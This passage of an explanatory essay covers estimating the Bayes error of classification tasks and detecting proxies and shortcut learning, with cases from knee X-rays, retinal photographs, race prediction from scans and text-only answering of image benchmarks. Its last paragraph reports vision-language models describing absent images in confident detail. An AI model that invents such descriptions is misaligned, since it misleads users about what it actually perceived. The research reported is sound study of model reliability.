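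If copying the nearest example's label is wrong 20% of the time in a two-class problem, the Bayes error lies between 11.3% and 20%. For C classes and a copying error rate of R, the lower limit is R / (1 + √(1 − CR/(C − 1))). *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2020) describes Snoopy, a program built around this formula. Teams can use it to check whether a target accuracy is realistic before paying to train large models.

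Real datasets are finite, so the nearest case may be quite different from the one in question. Its label is then a worse guide, and R is usually too high. The problem grows quickly with the number of features (measurements per input). In the guarantee that Renggli and colleagues use, one part of the gap between R and β shrinks in proportion to (1/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. Halving that part takes four times as much data with two features, about a thousand times with ten, and about a million times with twenty. Many datasets behave better than this worst case.

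Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 features, so researchers pass images through a network trained on other data and look for neighbours among its outputs. There are fewer outputs than pixel features, and similar images tend to have similar outputs. The network may discard useful information, so the Bayes error of its outputs can be higher than that of the images but never lower. Snoopy tries many such networks and keeps the lowest estimate.

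### Densities, trees and the cost of extra features

Density estimation models how each class is spread over the space of inputs. It places a small bell curve on every case and adds up the curves within each class. Where the totals for both classes are substantial, the classes overlap and even the best guess will often be wrong. The result depends heavily on the width chosen for the curves.

A divergence estimator measures how different the two classes' distributions are. One common version links all the cases into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links between cases of different classes. There are few such links when the classes are well separated. The nearest-neighbour method is similar, because it also depends on how often neighbouring cases have different labels.

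Artificial data is the easiest way to test how much data these methods need, because its true Bayes error is known. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) generated four kinds of two-class data with true Bayes errors from 1% to 49% and ran at least 2,500 simulations for each setting. They called an estimator usable if 95% of its estimation errors fell within a range less than 5 percentage points wide. Meeting this standard on all four kinds of data took about 1,000 cases per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four.

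In the hardest data, one class formed a central cluster and an outer shell, and the other class formed a shell between them. The table gives the width of the range that held 95% of the errors, in percentage points:

| Cases per class | 2 features | 4 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.0 | 12.9 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| 2,500 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 14.7 |

With 12 features and 2,500 cases per class, an estimate of 20% is compatible with a true error of about 13% to 27%. Even this range is optimistic, because Wheat and colleagues picked the most accurate estimator for each setting after seeing the true answers. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in most settings, but the best version changed with the number of features.

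Density estimation failed in a more misleading way. Its typical error on data made of several clusters, with 2,500 cases per class, rose from under 2 points with two features to almost 29 points with ten. An estimator that always returned zero would have done about as well. With many features, cases lie far apart, so the estimated density at each case comes almost entirely from that case's own bell curve. Its own class then looks overwhelmingly likely, and the classes seem not to overlap. Wheat and colleagues largely fixed this by leaving each case out when they calculated the density at its position, but their new estimator had its own biases and was never the most accurate.

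Ishida and colleagues found that putting a trained classifier's predicted probabilities into the formula for the Bayes error usually underestimated that error on artificial data, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. If a network assigns 99% probability to predictions that are right 80% of the time, the data will look much cleaner than they are.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Wheat and colleagues also tested the ideal classifier, which knows the exact distributions, on samples of 1,000 cases per class. In one set of simulations, its measured error was as much as 1.9 percentage points below the Bayes error in the middle 95% of runs.

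### Using soft labels and no inputs

The formula for the Bayes error needs only the probability of each label for each case. If those probabilities are available, nobody has to model the inputs at all. Ishida and colleagues proposed averaging them directly:

estimated β = average of min(c, 1 − c)

Here c is a soft label, the probability that the case is positive. In practice it is often the share of annotators who chose "positive". Suppose that many people judge whether each of five comments is rude:

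| Comment | Share who say "rude" (c) | Best guess | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | rude | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | rude | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | rude | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | not rude | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | not rude | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, so the estimated Bayes error is 0.8/5, or 16%, and the ceiling on accuracy is 84%. No model could do better on average at predicting what a randomly chosen annotator would say about these five comments.

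Exact soft labels are hard to get, but if the labels are exact, the estimate is right on average and converges quickly. With 10,000 cases, it is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability, regardless of the number of features. A hospital could calculate it from doctors' stated confidence without releasing any patient data.

### What agreement between two annotators implies

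Many datasets come with only an agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. That is enough to estimate a rough ceiling on accuracy, because the disagreement rate equals Cover and Hart's nearest-neighbour error. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour supplies a second independent label for the same input, just as a second annotator does. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) points out this equivalence.

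If two annotators agree on 70% of yes-or-no items, the best possible accuracy at predicting a single annotator's label is between 70% and about 82%.

The lower end is 70% because copying one annotator's answer correctly predicts another's 70% of the time, and the best model does at least as well by giving the more popular answer to every item. Its accuracy is exactly 70% if annotators are unanimous on 40% of the items and evenly split on the other 60%. It then gets all of the first group right and half of the second, which is 0.4 + 0.3.

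Substituting the 30% disagreement rate for R in Cover and Hart's lower limit gives the upper end. The Bayes error is at least (1 − √(1 − 0.6))/2, or 18.4%, so accuracy can't exceed 81.6%. A model could reach this figure if annotators split roughly 82 to 18 on every item. Two annotators would then agree with probability 0.816² + 0.184², or 0.70, which matches the 30% disagreement rate.

| Agreement between two annotators | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
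|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

The maximum accuracy can be a little higher when there are more than two possible answers, because annotators who don't choose the most common answer may also disagree with each other. With ten classes and 70% agreement, Cover and Hart's formula gives a maximum of 83.5%. Gottschling and colleagues use a looser limit that holds for any number of classes. When two annotators give different answers, any single prediction doesn't match at least one of them, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate and accuracy can't exceed 85%.

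These limits apply to labels from a single annotator. If the test label is a majority vote, the ceiling can be much higher. When every item is split 82 to 18, a vote of three annotators picks the more popular answer about 91% of the time, so a model could reach that accuracy without using a proxy. If instead some items are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, the vote on each split item is still equally likely to go either way, and the ceiling stays at 70%.

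The two annotators must also be drawn at random from the same pool and work independently. If they discuss the items or both see a suggested answer, they will agree more often and the calculated ceiling will be too high.

### When a vision transformer beat the estimate

Ishida and colleagues tried their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They used CIFAR-10H, for which another team had collected about 50 people's labels for each of the 10,000 test images. They grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways, for example animals against artefacts, and calculated the Bayes error from the share of annotators who put each image in each group.

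A vision transformer, a type of neural network, had a lower error than the estimate in all four groupings. Taken at face value, this means it did better than any classifier can. In one grouping, it got only about five of the 10,000 images wrong.

The network's error was below the estimated minimum. The researchers first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set, which includes exact and near duplicates of training images. Replacing the duplicates raised its error slightly, and testing it on fresh images collected to resemble the originals raised its error much more. But the error on the fresh images was still below the estimated minimum, so overfitting could not be the whole explanation.

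The two sets of labels were collected differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 had searched the internet for terms such as "cat", shrunk the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove mislabeled ones. The later annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among all ten classes. An image that was obviously a cat at full size might look to them like a brown smudge, and their uncertainty raised the estimated Bayes error. But the original label was still "cat", and the network could learn to predict it.

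When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the network on labels drawn from the annotators' answers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. This result supports the explanation less strongly than the known difference in how people made the two sets of labels, because no network's average error on labels drawn this way can fall below the estimate except through sampling luck. If 80% of annotators call an image a cat, for example, any prediction for that image is wrong at least 20% of the time against a label drawn from their answers. The excess would therefore have disappeared even if the network had overfitted badly.

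Ishida and colleagues gathered several annotations for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and grouped the classes into tops and everything else. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.478%, and an ordinary network scored on the annotators' labels had an error of 3.852%. A better network could therefore lower the error on that test by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

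They also applied the method to acceptance decisions at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. They averaged each paper's review scores, weighted by the reviewers' confidence, and used the actual decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated error was 6.8% for 2017, 9.6% for 2022 and 8.0% for 2023.

This is the error of the best prediction from the average score. A model that could also read the reviewers' comments might legitimately have a lower error, because two papers with the same average can have very different reviews. The label is the conference's decision, which is only a stand-in for the paper's quality. If the conference consistently rejected a certain kind of good paper, its decisions would be easy to predict and the estimated error would be low.

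### Too few labels and distorted labels

An average of a few annotators' answers is a noisy soft label, and the noise biases the estimate of irreducible error downward. Suppose the population is evenly split on an item, so the true minimum error is 50%. With one annotator, the estimate is zero because there is no disagreement to measure. Three annotators must split 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, so the estimate, which is the minority's share of the answers, averages 25%. With 50 annotators, it averages about 44%.

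Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* that this bias can only lower the estimate. With m annotators, it shrinks as 1/m when most items have a clear majority, but only as 1/√m for evenly split items. So a small number of annotators could not have caused the CIFAR-10 paradox, where the estimate was too high.

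For 10,000 images with 50 labels each, the earlier bound on the bias, from Ishida and colleagues, was 0.557. That bound is uninformative because the Bayes error of a two-class problem can't exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

Ushio and colleagues got that figure by assuming that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the vision transformer's error on the original labels. But the annotators' labels are noisier than the originals, so their Bayes error is presumably higher. If it were 0.5%, the same formula would give a bound of about 0.0095. That is still much tighter than 0.557, but large compared with the differences between the best networks on CIFAR-10.

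Distorted soft labels are harder to deal with. Annotators may be more hesitant than the evidence warrants, as they were on the shrunken images, or a language model may give overconfident probabilities. A natural remedy is calibration, which adjusts the probabilities until they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the items marked "70%" are positive.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated labels aren't enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately. Suppose that half the items are positive and the two classes are perfectly distinguishable, so the true Bayes error is zero. Someone who marks every item "50%" is perfectly calibrated, because half of those items are positive, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%. More generally, perfectly calibrated labels that lump easy and hard items together can make the estimate too high but never too low.

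One recommended method, isotonic calibration, uses only the order of the soft labels. It sorts the items from least to most likely positive and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits one actual label per item. If five sorted items have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because the method averages the third and fourth labels, which are out of order. The estimated error would be (0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 20%, though a real application needs far more than five items.

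With isotonic calibration, the estimate of irreducible error converges to the true value if the soft labels rank the items correctly, even if every label's value is wrong. Calibration can't fix labels that rank items badly, such as a label of 50% for every item. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncalibrated estimates were far above the errors of trained networks, and isotonic calibration brought them down to plausible levels.

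The effect of each bias on a search for excess accuracy depends only on its direction:

| Source of bias | Estimated error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours too far apart | usually too high | false alarm |
| A transformation that discards information | too high | false alarm |
| Annotators who saw less than the people who made the test labels | too high | false alarm |
| Calibrated labels that lump items together | too high | false alarm |
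| Density estimates with many features | too low | hides an excess |
| Overconfident classifier probabilities | too low | hides an excess |
| Few annotators per item | too low | hides an excess |

Several of these effects can act at once and partly cancel. For example, when the nearest-neighbour error is too high but the formula gives the lowest Bayes error compatible with it, the final estimate could be too high or too low.

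### Testing estimators with added noise

On real data nobody knows the true Bayes error, so it is hard to tell which estimator to trust. FeeBee, a test described by Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, gets round this by making the data worse by a known amount. It picks a share ρ of the cases at random and replaces their labels with labels drawn evenly from all C classes. If the original Bayes error was β, the new one is

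β + ρ(1 − 1/C − β)

Randomly replacing labels shrinks all the class probabilities at a given input by the same factor and adds the same constant to each. The most likely class stays the most likely, so the best guess doesn't change, but it is wrong more often by a calculable amount.

The original β is still unknown, but it lies between zero and the error of the best known model. For CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, that error was 0.5% at the time. After FeeBee randomizes half the labels, the true Bayes error must be between 45% and 45.25%. An estimate of 35% is therefore too low. FeeBee repeats this for noise levels from zero to one and adds up how far the estimates fall outside the allowed range. A perfect estimator scores 0, and random guessing scores 1.

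Renggli and colleagues ran the test on three image collections and three text collections. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour methods scored between 0.03 and 0.05 for their lower limits on the Bayes error, the tree method scored 0.07, and density estimation scored 0.36. Text was harder, and the best score was 0.29 on a set of short sentences from film reviews with only 872 test cases. No method was consistently best at both the lower and the upper limit.

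These scores assume the best settings for each method, which a user can't normally identify. Choosing the settings that gave the lowest estimate on the unaltered data barely worsened the scores of the single-neighbour and tree methods. It made density estimation much worse, by up to 0.69 on the same scale, because this criterion favours bad settings that always produce an error estimate of zero.

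FeeBee's test becomes less strict as the error of the best known model rises. On Yelp reviews, that model had an error of 27.8%, so the permitted band was very wide. A nearest-neighbour method got a perfect score of 0.00 for its lower limit although it visibly failed to follow the added noise. FeeBee also spreads its noise evenly, while human mistakes are concentrated in cases that are hard to tell apart. An estimator could handle evenly spread noise much better than human mistakes.

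Ushio and colleagues used the same test to compare calibration methods. On Fashion-MNIST, isotonic calibration scored 0.0024 and beta calibration, a popular alternative, scored 0.088. Choosing the wrong method would have produced a much poorer estimate from the same annotations.

### What the estimates can reveal about proxies

An estimator with a perfect score on FeeBee still counts proxies as signal. In the earlier example with a 60% signal and a 95% artefact, it would correctly report an error of about 5%.

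A researcher can get a more useful number by giving the estimator only the intended signal. For retinal photographs, this might be a handful of blood vessel measurements. This also suits nearest-neighbour methods, which need few features to be accurate. But the result is a ceiling on performance from those measurements alone. A model given the whole photograph could exceed it by using anatomy that nobody measured.

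The conclusions we can draw from an annotator-based estimate depend on where the test labels came from. If the label is an annotator's opinion, such as whether a comment is rude, disagreement among annotators limits how accurately a model can predict it from the comment. A model can stay within this limit while using a proxy that also influences the annotators. For example, if people tend to call long comments rude, a model that looks only at length can score well and still be below the limit. To exceed the limit, a model needs information about the particular label beyond what the comment provides. It might have seen the test labels in training, or it might be able to tell which annotator judged the comment and have learned that person's habits.

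If the label records a fact, such as a patient's sex or diagnosis, annotators' uncertainty reflects only what they could perceive. For predicting sex from retinal photographs, eye specialists' soft labels would put the accuracy ceiling near 50%, far below what networks probably achieve from real anatomy. Once calibrated against the true labels, soft labels can be used to estimate how accurate a prediction based on human judgement can be. If the annotators saw only the intended signal, the ceiling for that signal is at least that high and may be much higher.

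## Experiments with targets the input should not reveal

Calculating a ceiling is difficult when the intended signal may carry some information about the target. If it carries none, the ceiling is chance, an AUC of 0.5. Researchers can keep the images and the network they plan to use, replace the label with something the images shouldn't reveal, and train as usual. If the model beats chance on new cases and there is no leakage, proxies in the data must predict the new label. The same proxies may be available to a model trained on the original label.

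The brain-wave study that labelled recordings only by block was an experiment with a target the input should not reveal. Its near-perfect accuracy measured how easily a model could recognize the block.

### Negative controls

Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control. Suppose older people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die over the following winter. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. To test the second explanation, a researcher can repeat the analysis with fractures instead of deaths. Flu vaccines don't prevent fractures, so if vaccinated people have fewer, the two groups probably differed in health from the start.

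Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the term in epidemiology in 2010. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their two conditions. The exposure (here the vaccine) must not cause the control outcome, and the control outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. For a model that diagnoses arthritis from X-rays, the anatomy in the images must therefore carry no information about the control label, and the proxies for arthritis must also predict the control label.

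If the input does reveal the target, a real signal will look like a proxy. If the target is unrelated to the proxies, the control may find nothing even though the data are full of them. For example, a knee doesn't show whether its owner was born on an even-numbered day of the month, but this is also unrelated to which hospital the patient attends, so a model couldn't predict it by recognizing the hospital.

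Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the biases of the main analysis. They also warn that a control can give a null result because two biases cancel or because the sample is too small. With 200 test cases in each class, the AUC of a model that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.029, so a true AUC of 0.55 could easily be mistaken for chance. The standard error falls to 0.009 with 2,000 cases in each class, which is small enough to distinguish 0.55 from chance.

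Subtracting the control's result from the main one doesn't generally remove the proxies' contribution. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) explain in *Negative controls* that the bias needn't have the same size, or even the same direction, in the two analyses. Suppose a model predicts arthritis with an AUC of 0.80 and the control label with 0.65, which is 0.15 above chance. Proxies could account for more than 0.15 of the arthritis AUC, because a patient's clinic might predict arthritis strongly and the control label weakly.

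One response is to use many controls. In two drug-safety studies, Schuemie and colleagues used 37 and 67 drugs that shouldn't cause the side effect in question, and treated the spread of the resulting estimates as the range that bias alone could produce. A team could do the same with images by training on dozens of implausible labels and checking whether the AUC for the real target is clearly higher than the AUCs for those labels. This works only if the controls are subject to the same biases as the real target, and it makes genuine effects easier to miss.

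### Why shuffled labels are a different test

Shuffling the labels is a more familiar check. Researchers randomly reassign the existing labels among the cases, retrain the model, and expect it to do no better than chance. But shuffling breaks every link between input and label, including those that run through proxies.

Suppose two hospitals supply the same number of images, and 80% of the patients at one and 20% at the other have the disease. A model that only recognizes the hospital is right 80% of the time. Shuffling the labels across all the images gives about half of each hospital's images a positive label, so the model's accuracy falls to 50%. The accuracy of a model that had learned real signs of disease would also fall to 50%.

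Shuffling the labels can reveal faults in the procedure. If a team uses all the cases to pick the most predictive features and only then sets some aside for testing, its model can score above chance even on shuffled labels. Shuffling reveals this fault only if the team reruns the whole procedure, including feature selection, on the shuffled data.

In one variation, researchers preserve a suspected proxy, such as the hospital, by shuffling labels only among patients of the same hospital. If one hospital had 80% positive labels and another had 20%, those rates stay the same, but individual patients' anatomy no longer predicts their labels, except where it reveals the hospital. If a model retrained on the shuffled labels is still right 80% of the time, the hospital alone can produce that accuracy. This test requires knowing which proxy to preserve, whereas an implausible target can reveal the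 effect of proxies that nobody has listed.

### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of knee disease.

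In the poster *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, on the same collection of X-rays. The model identified with over 95% accuracy which clinic had produced an X-ray. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed considerably between clinics, so a model could use the clinic to predict them.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' institution, attributes the diet predictions to confounders such as X-ray equipment and the markers clinics place on images. It also mentions clues to race and sex, and reports that a network could learn to predict the year of an X-ray. All of these could correlate with diet. For example, men and women differ in how much beer they drink, and people eat more refried beans in some regions than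 in others.

A little arithmetic shows how strong such a link would have to be. If a share a of the people who avoid a food have some trait, and a share b of everyone else, a model that uses only that trait has an AUC of

½ + (a − b)/2

An AUC of 0.63 therefore requires a gap of 26 percentage points, for example if 60% of the people who avoid beans, but only 34% of the others, attended a certain group of clinics. For beer, the gap would have to be 46 points, which is a lot for one trait, so the model probably combined several.

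The researchers tried to remove the confounders but had only marginal success. According to Hill, a model that could no longer learn one confounder would learn another it had previously ignored, much as the VPN traffic classifier did when it lost the port and sequence numbers.

The best possible performance for beer may be slightly above chance, since beer drinkers may weigh more on average and extra weight can damage knees. But the effect would have to be large to explain the results. If a model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.63 means that the group averages are 0.47 standard deviations apart, and 0.73 means 0.87. It's hard to believe that people who dislike refried beans differ by half a standard deviation in knee anatomy, unless something else, such as sex, connects the two.

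The experiment measures which proxies are available in these X-rays. It can't show that a network trained to detect arthritis would use them, because that network could also learn from real signs of arthritis. But a researcher who predicts a new outcome from the same images with an AUC of 0.7 has little evidence that the images contain real signs of that outcome, because the experiment's network predicted beer consumption with a higher AUC.

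### Sex from retinal photographs

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* reports that networks trained on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients could predict a patient's sex. The AUC was 0.97 both for 12,026 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and for 999 patients from an American eye-screening service. Before 2017, sex might have seemed a good negative control for retinal photographs, since eye specialists knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas.

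The American clinics used several camera models, but UK Biobank used only one, so differences between camera models couldn't have revealed the sex of its participants. However, UK Biobank and the clinics also supplied training images, so neither test group came from a new source.

The researchers also produced heatmaps of the areas that seemed to matter for each prediction. Three ophthalmologists, who didn't know what the heatmaps were meant to explain, examined 100 for each target. For sex, the heatmaps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of images and the blood vessels in 71%, but also nonspecific features in 50%. This only modestly supports a biological explanation. The heatmaps came from smaller networks trained separately, which may not have used the same features as the networks with the AUC of 0.97.

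Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the figure. Korot and colleagues came close a year later with 0.93. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes another network, by Munk and colleagues, with an AUC of only 0.80 from the same type of photograph. Korot's network seemed to rely on the fovea, and Munk's on the optic disc.

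Measurements that people can check provide more convincing evidence. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes earlier work by the same team on young adults, in which a simple statistical model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 from the paths of the blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc, and the colour around it. Women's discs were more oval, their retinas reflected more green and blue light, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

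Together these features separate the two groups far better than the largest single difference that Delavari and colleagues found, which was 0.3 standard deviations. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 standard deviations, and 0.97 to 2.7. When features are independent, the squares of their differences add up, so about 13 features with a difference of 0.3 would give an AUC of 0.78, and about 80 would give 0.97. A specialist looking at any one of these features would see the two groups overlap almost completely. Combining dozens of small differences in this way would explain how networks succeed where experts notice nothing, but nothing so far proves that networks do this.

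*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still calls the specific features behind the networks' predictions of sex elusive. But at least part of the signal is anatomical, so sex is now clearly a poor negative control for fundus images.

### Race from X-rays and scans

Radiologists generally assumed that medical images don't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. On chest X-rays from three large American collections, the AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, and from 0.91 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on the other two collections. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients using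 chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck.

The researchers then looked for an explanation. They tested how well other information predicted race without any image, and whether the networks still worked when they removed or held constant a possible source:

| Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
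| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, mainly bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

Other tests altered the images. Networks kept working when a filter left only fine texture and the pictures no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team. They did better than chance even with images of 4 by 4 pixels. Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Performance also held up for networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't isolate the features responsible.

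These tests rule out several simple explanations. Under the normal-curve assumption, reaching an AUC of 0.95 would take about 170 independent confounders as weak as body mass index. But an image may contain much more than the records. Body mass index doesn't describe where a person carries fat, and a list of diagnoses omits how severe each disease is. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits poorly with the other results. Equalizing the diseases may have left fewer images for training, but the main text doesn't discuss the drop.

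The paper also assumes that staff in two of the collections took X-rays in the same way regardless of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarizes two later studies that challenge this assumption. William Lotter (2024) found that technical factors, such as the view, contribute substantially to the prediction of race. The view is the direction in which the rays pass through the chest, and it often depends on whether a patient is well enough to stand. Burns and colleagues (2023) showed that the counts of dark and light pixels are enough to predict race, without the pixels' positions. Exposure settings and image processing can change those counts, but so can the patient's body.

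If American hospitals share such habits, a network that relies on them could also score well on data from another American hospital. High AUCs on outside data make it unlikely that the network relies on a quirk of one hospital, but they don't show that the signal is anatomical.

Heart ultrasound provides the clearest demonstration of how a confounder can produce a race prediction. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on one standard view at a Los Angeles hospital predicted race with AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60. Predictions made from only a list of the patients' other illnesses distinguished White patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62.

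The team then built datasets that varied the overlap between race and sex. At a setting of 80%, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. When the sexes were balanced, the AUC for identifying White patients was 0.57. As the overlap approached 100%, it rose towards 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex. Age had a similar effect. Changing the racial mix barely affected predictions of sex, whose AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. One would expect these results if heart images contain clear signs of sex and few of race.

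That result may not apply to chest X-rays, where the AUCs were much higher. But results from another kind of heart scan also suggest that the organ of interest isn't the main source of the signal. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) trained models to distinguish Black from White participants from heart MRI scans. The models seemed to rely mostly on areas outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around it reduced accuracy almost to chance. The surrounding area includes the chest wall and any artefacts at the edges, so this result doesn't identify what the models were using there.

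In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the differences between X-rays of patients of different races. They trained a network to classify chest X-rays by whether the patient was Asian, Black or White, with about 75% accuracy, and selected images that it classified as White or Asian with over 95% confidence. A second system compared the two sets and described differences in medical devices, such as the position of breathing tubes and of ports for injecting drugs. It also described the Asian patients' images as normal more often. Shen and colleagues conclude that factors other than biology largely drive the prediction.

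This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The system describes images in the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it can easily mention a tube but not a subtle difference in texture or brightness. On the team's own benchmark, its top-ranked description was correct only 47% of the time. And a difference between two sets of images isn't necessarily what the network used to separate them.

The source of the race signal in X-rays is therefore still uncertain, and there may be more than one. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from patients' vital signs alone.

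Even a very strong signal may have little influence on a model trained for something else. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases in X-rays, froze it, and tested how well its internal features predicted race. The AUC was 0.64 on one of the collections that Gichoya and colleagues had used and 0.62 on another, compared with about 0.98 for networks trained to predict race. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 but left the 0.64 unchanged. The disease network apparently retained little of the available information about race, and these figures don't show whether it used what it retained for its diagnoses.

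### When a target is implausible enough

The safest control labels are those that researchers assign themselves. The block numbers in the brain-wave study couldn't have affected how a brain responds to a picture of a dog. For images, a team could flip a coin for each scanner and label all of its images with the result. A model that predicts the label for new patients must be distinguishing the scanners, though perhaps partly through differences between their patients.

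Judging whether an input could reveal a naturally occurring target depends on how the target could affect the input. Sex influences tissue growth throughout the body, so there was reason to expect some trace of it in the eye, even though nobody had found one. Self-reported race correlates with ancestry, illness, living conditions and medical care, and any of these could affect an X-ray. In both cases, people believed the images did not reveal the target mainly because experts could not see it, which is weak evidence about what a network can detect by adding up many small differences.

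Any direct effect of eating refried beans on the knee would have to be tiny, but the observed AUC requires a large one, so the argument doesn't depend on what radiologists can see. The same reasoning works for targets that aren't strictly impossible to predict, as long as the largest plausible effect is much too small to explain the result.

The same comparison works for targets that are only partly implausible. Earlier reports of thinner nerve fibre layers make it reasonable to expect some trace of autism in retinal photographs, but not the perfect separation that Kim and colleagues reported. It helps to write down the largest believable effect before training the model, because after seeing a surprising result, people can easily think of a mechanism to explain it or declare the target impossible.

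## Tests that remove the signal or change the data source

The experiments with implausible targets keep the images and replace the label, but two other designs keep the label. A partial-input test deletes the intended signal and measures how accurate a model can still be. Any accuracy above chance must come from something else in the input. A cross-source test keeps the task but takes the test cases from a different hospital, publisher or website. If the model relies on a proxy that exists only in the original source, its accuracy drops.

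### X-rays without lungs and sentences without premises

In 2020, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. They had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from others. Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and trained networks on the rest. The results were similar to those from whole images, so the networks were probably recognizing which collection each image came from.

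The opposite edit, keeping only the lungs, removes text markers and borders but not proxies that affect every pixel. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the images and still found a bias linked to the database. Differences in contrast or sharpness could explain this bias. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect only such differences. Five network designs had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on images meant to have no such difference between the classes, and they separated the classes perfectly once the researchers added one. If such a network can separate the positive and negative images of a real collection, contrast or sharpness alone predicts the label.

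In 2018, language researchers tested models on partial inputs. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar", and a hypothesis, such as "The man is asleep", and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Without the premise, a model should be right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right about 67% of the time on one standard collection and 53% on another. Poliak and colleagues found the same weakness in several other collections. The people paid to write the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "not" in contradictions.

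These teams trained new models on the partial input. Giving partial input to a model already trained on complete input takes less compute and is usual for large commercial models. But without retraining, a model may fail only because the input is unfamiliar, so its score tends to underestimate how well a model could predict the target from the remaining input. This happened when connection identifiers were removed from the packet classifier's input.

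### Image questions with no image

Vision-language models take both images and text, and developers measure their visual ability with questions about images. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which covers university-level subjects.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and models often described the missing images in confident detail.

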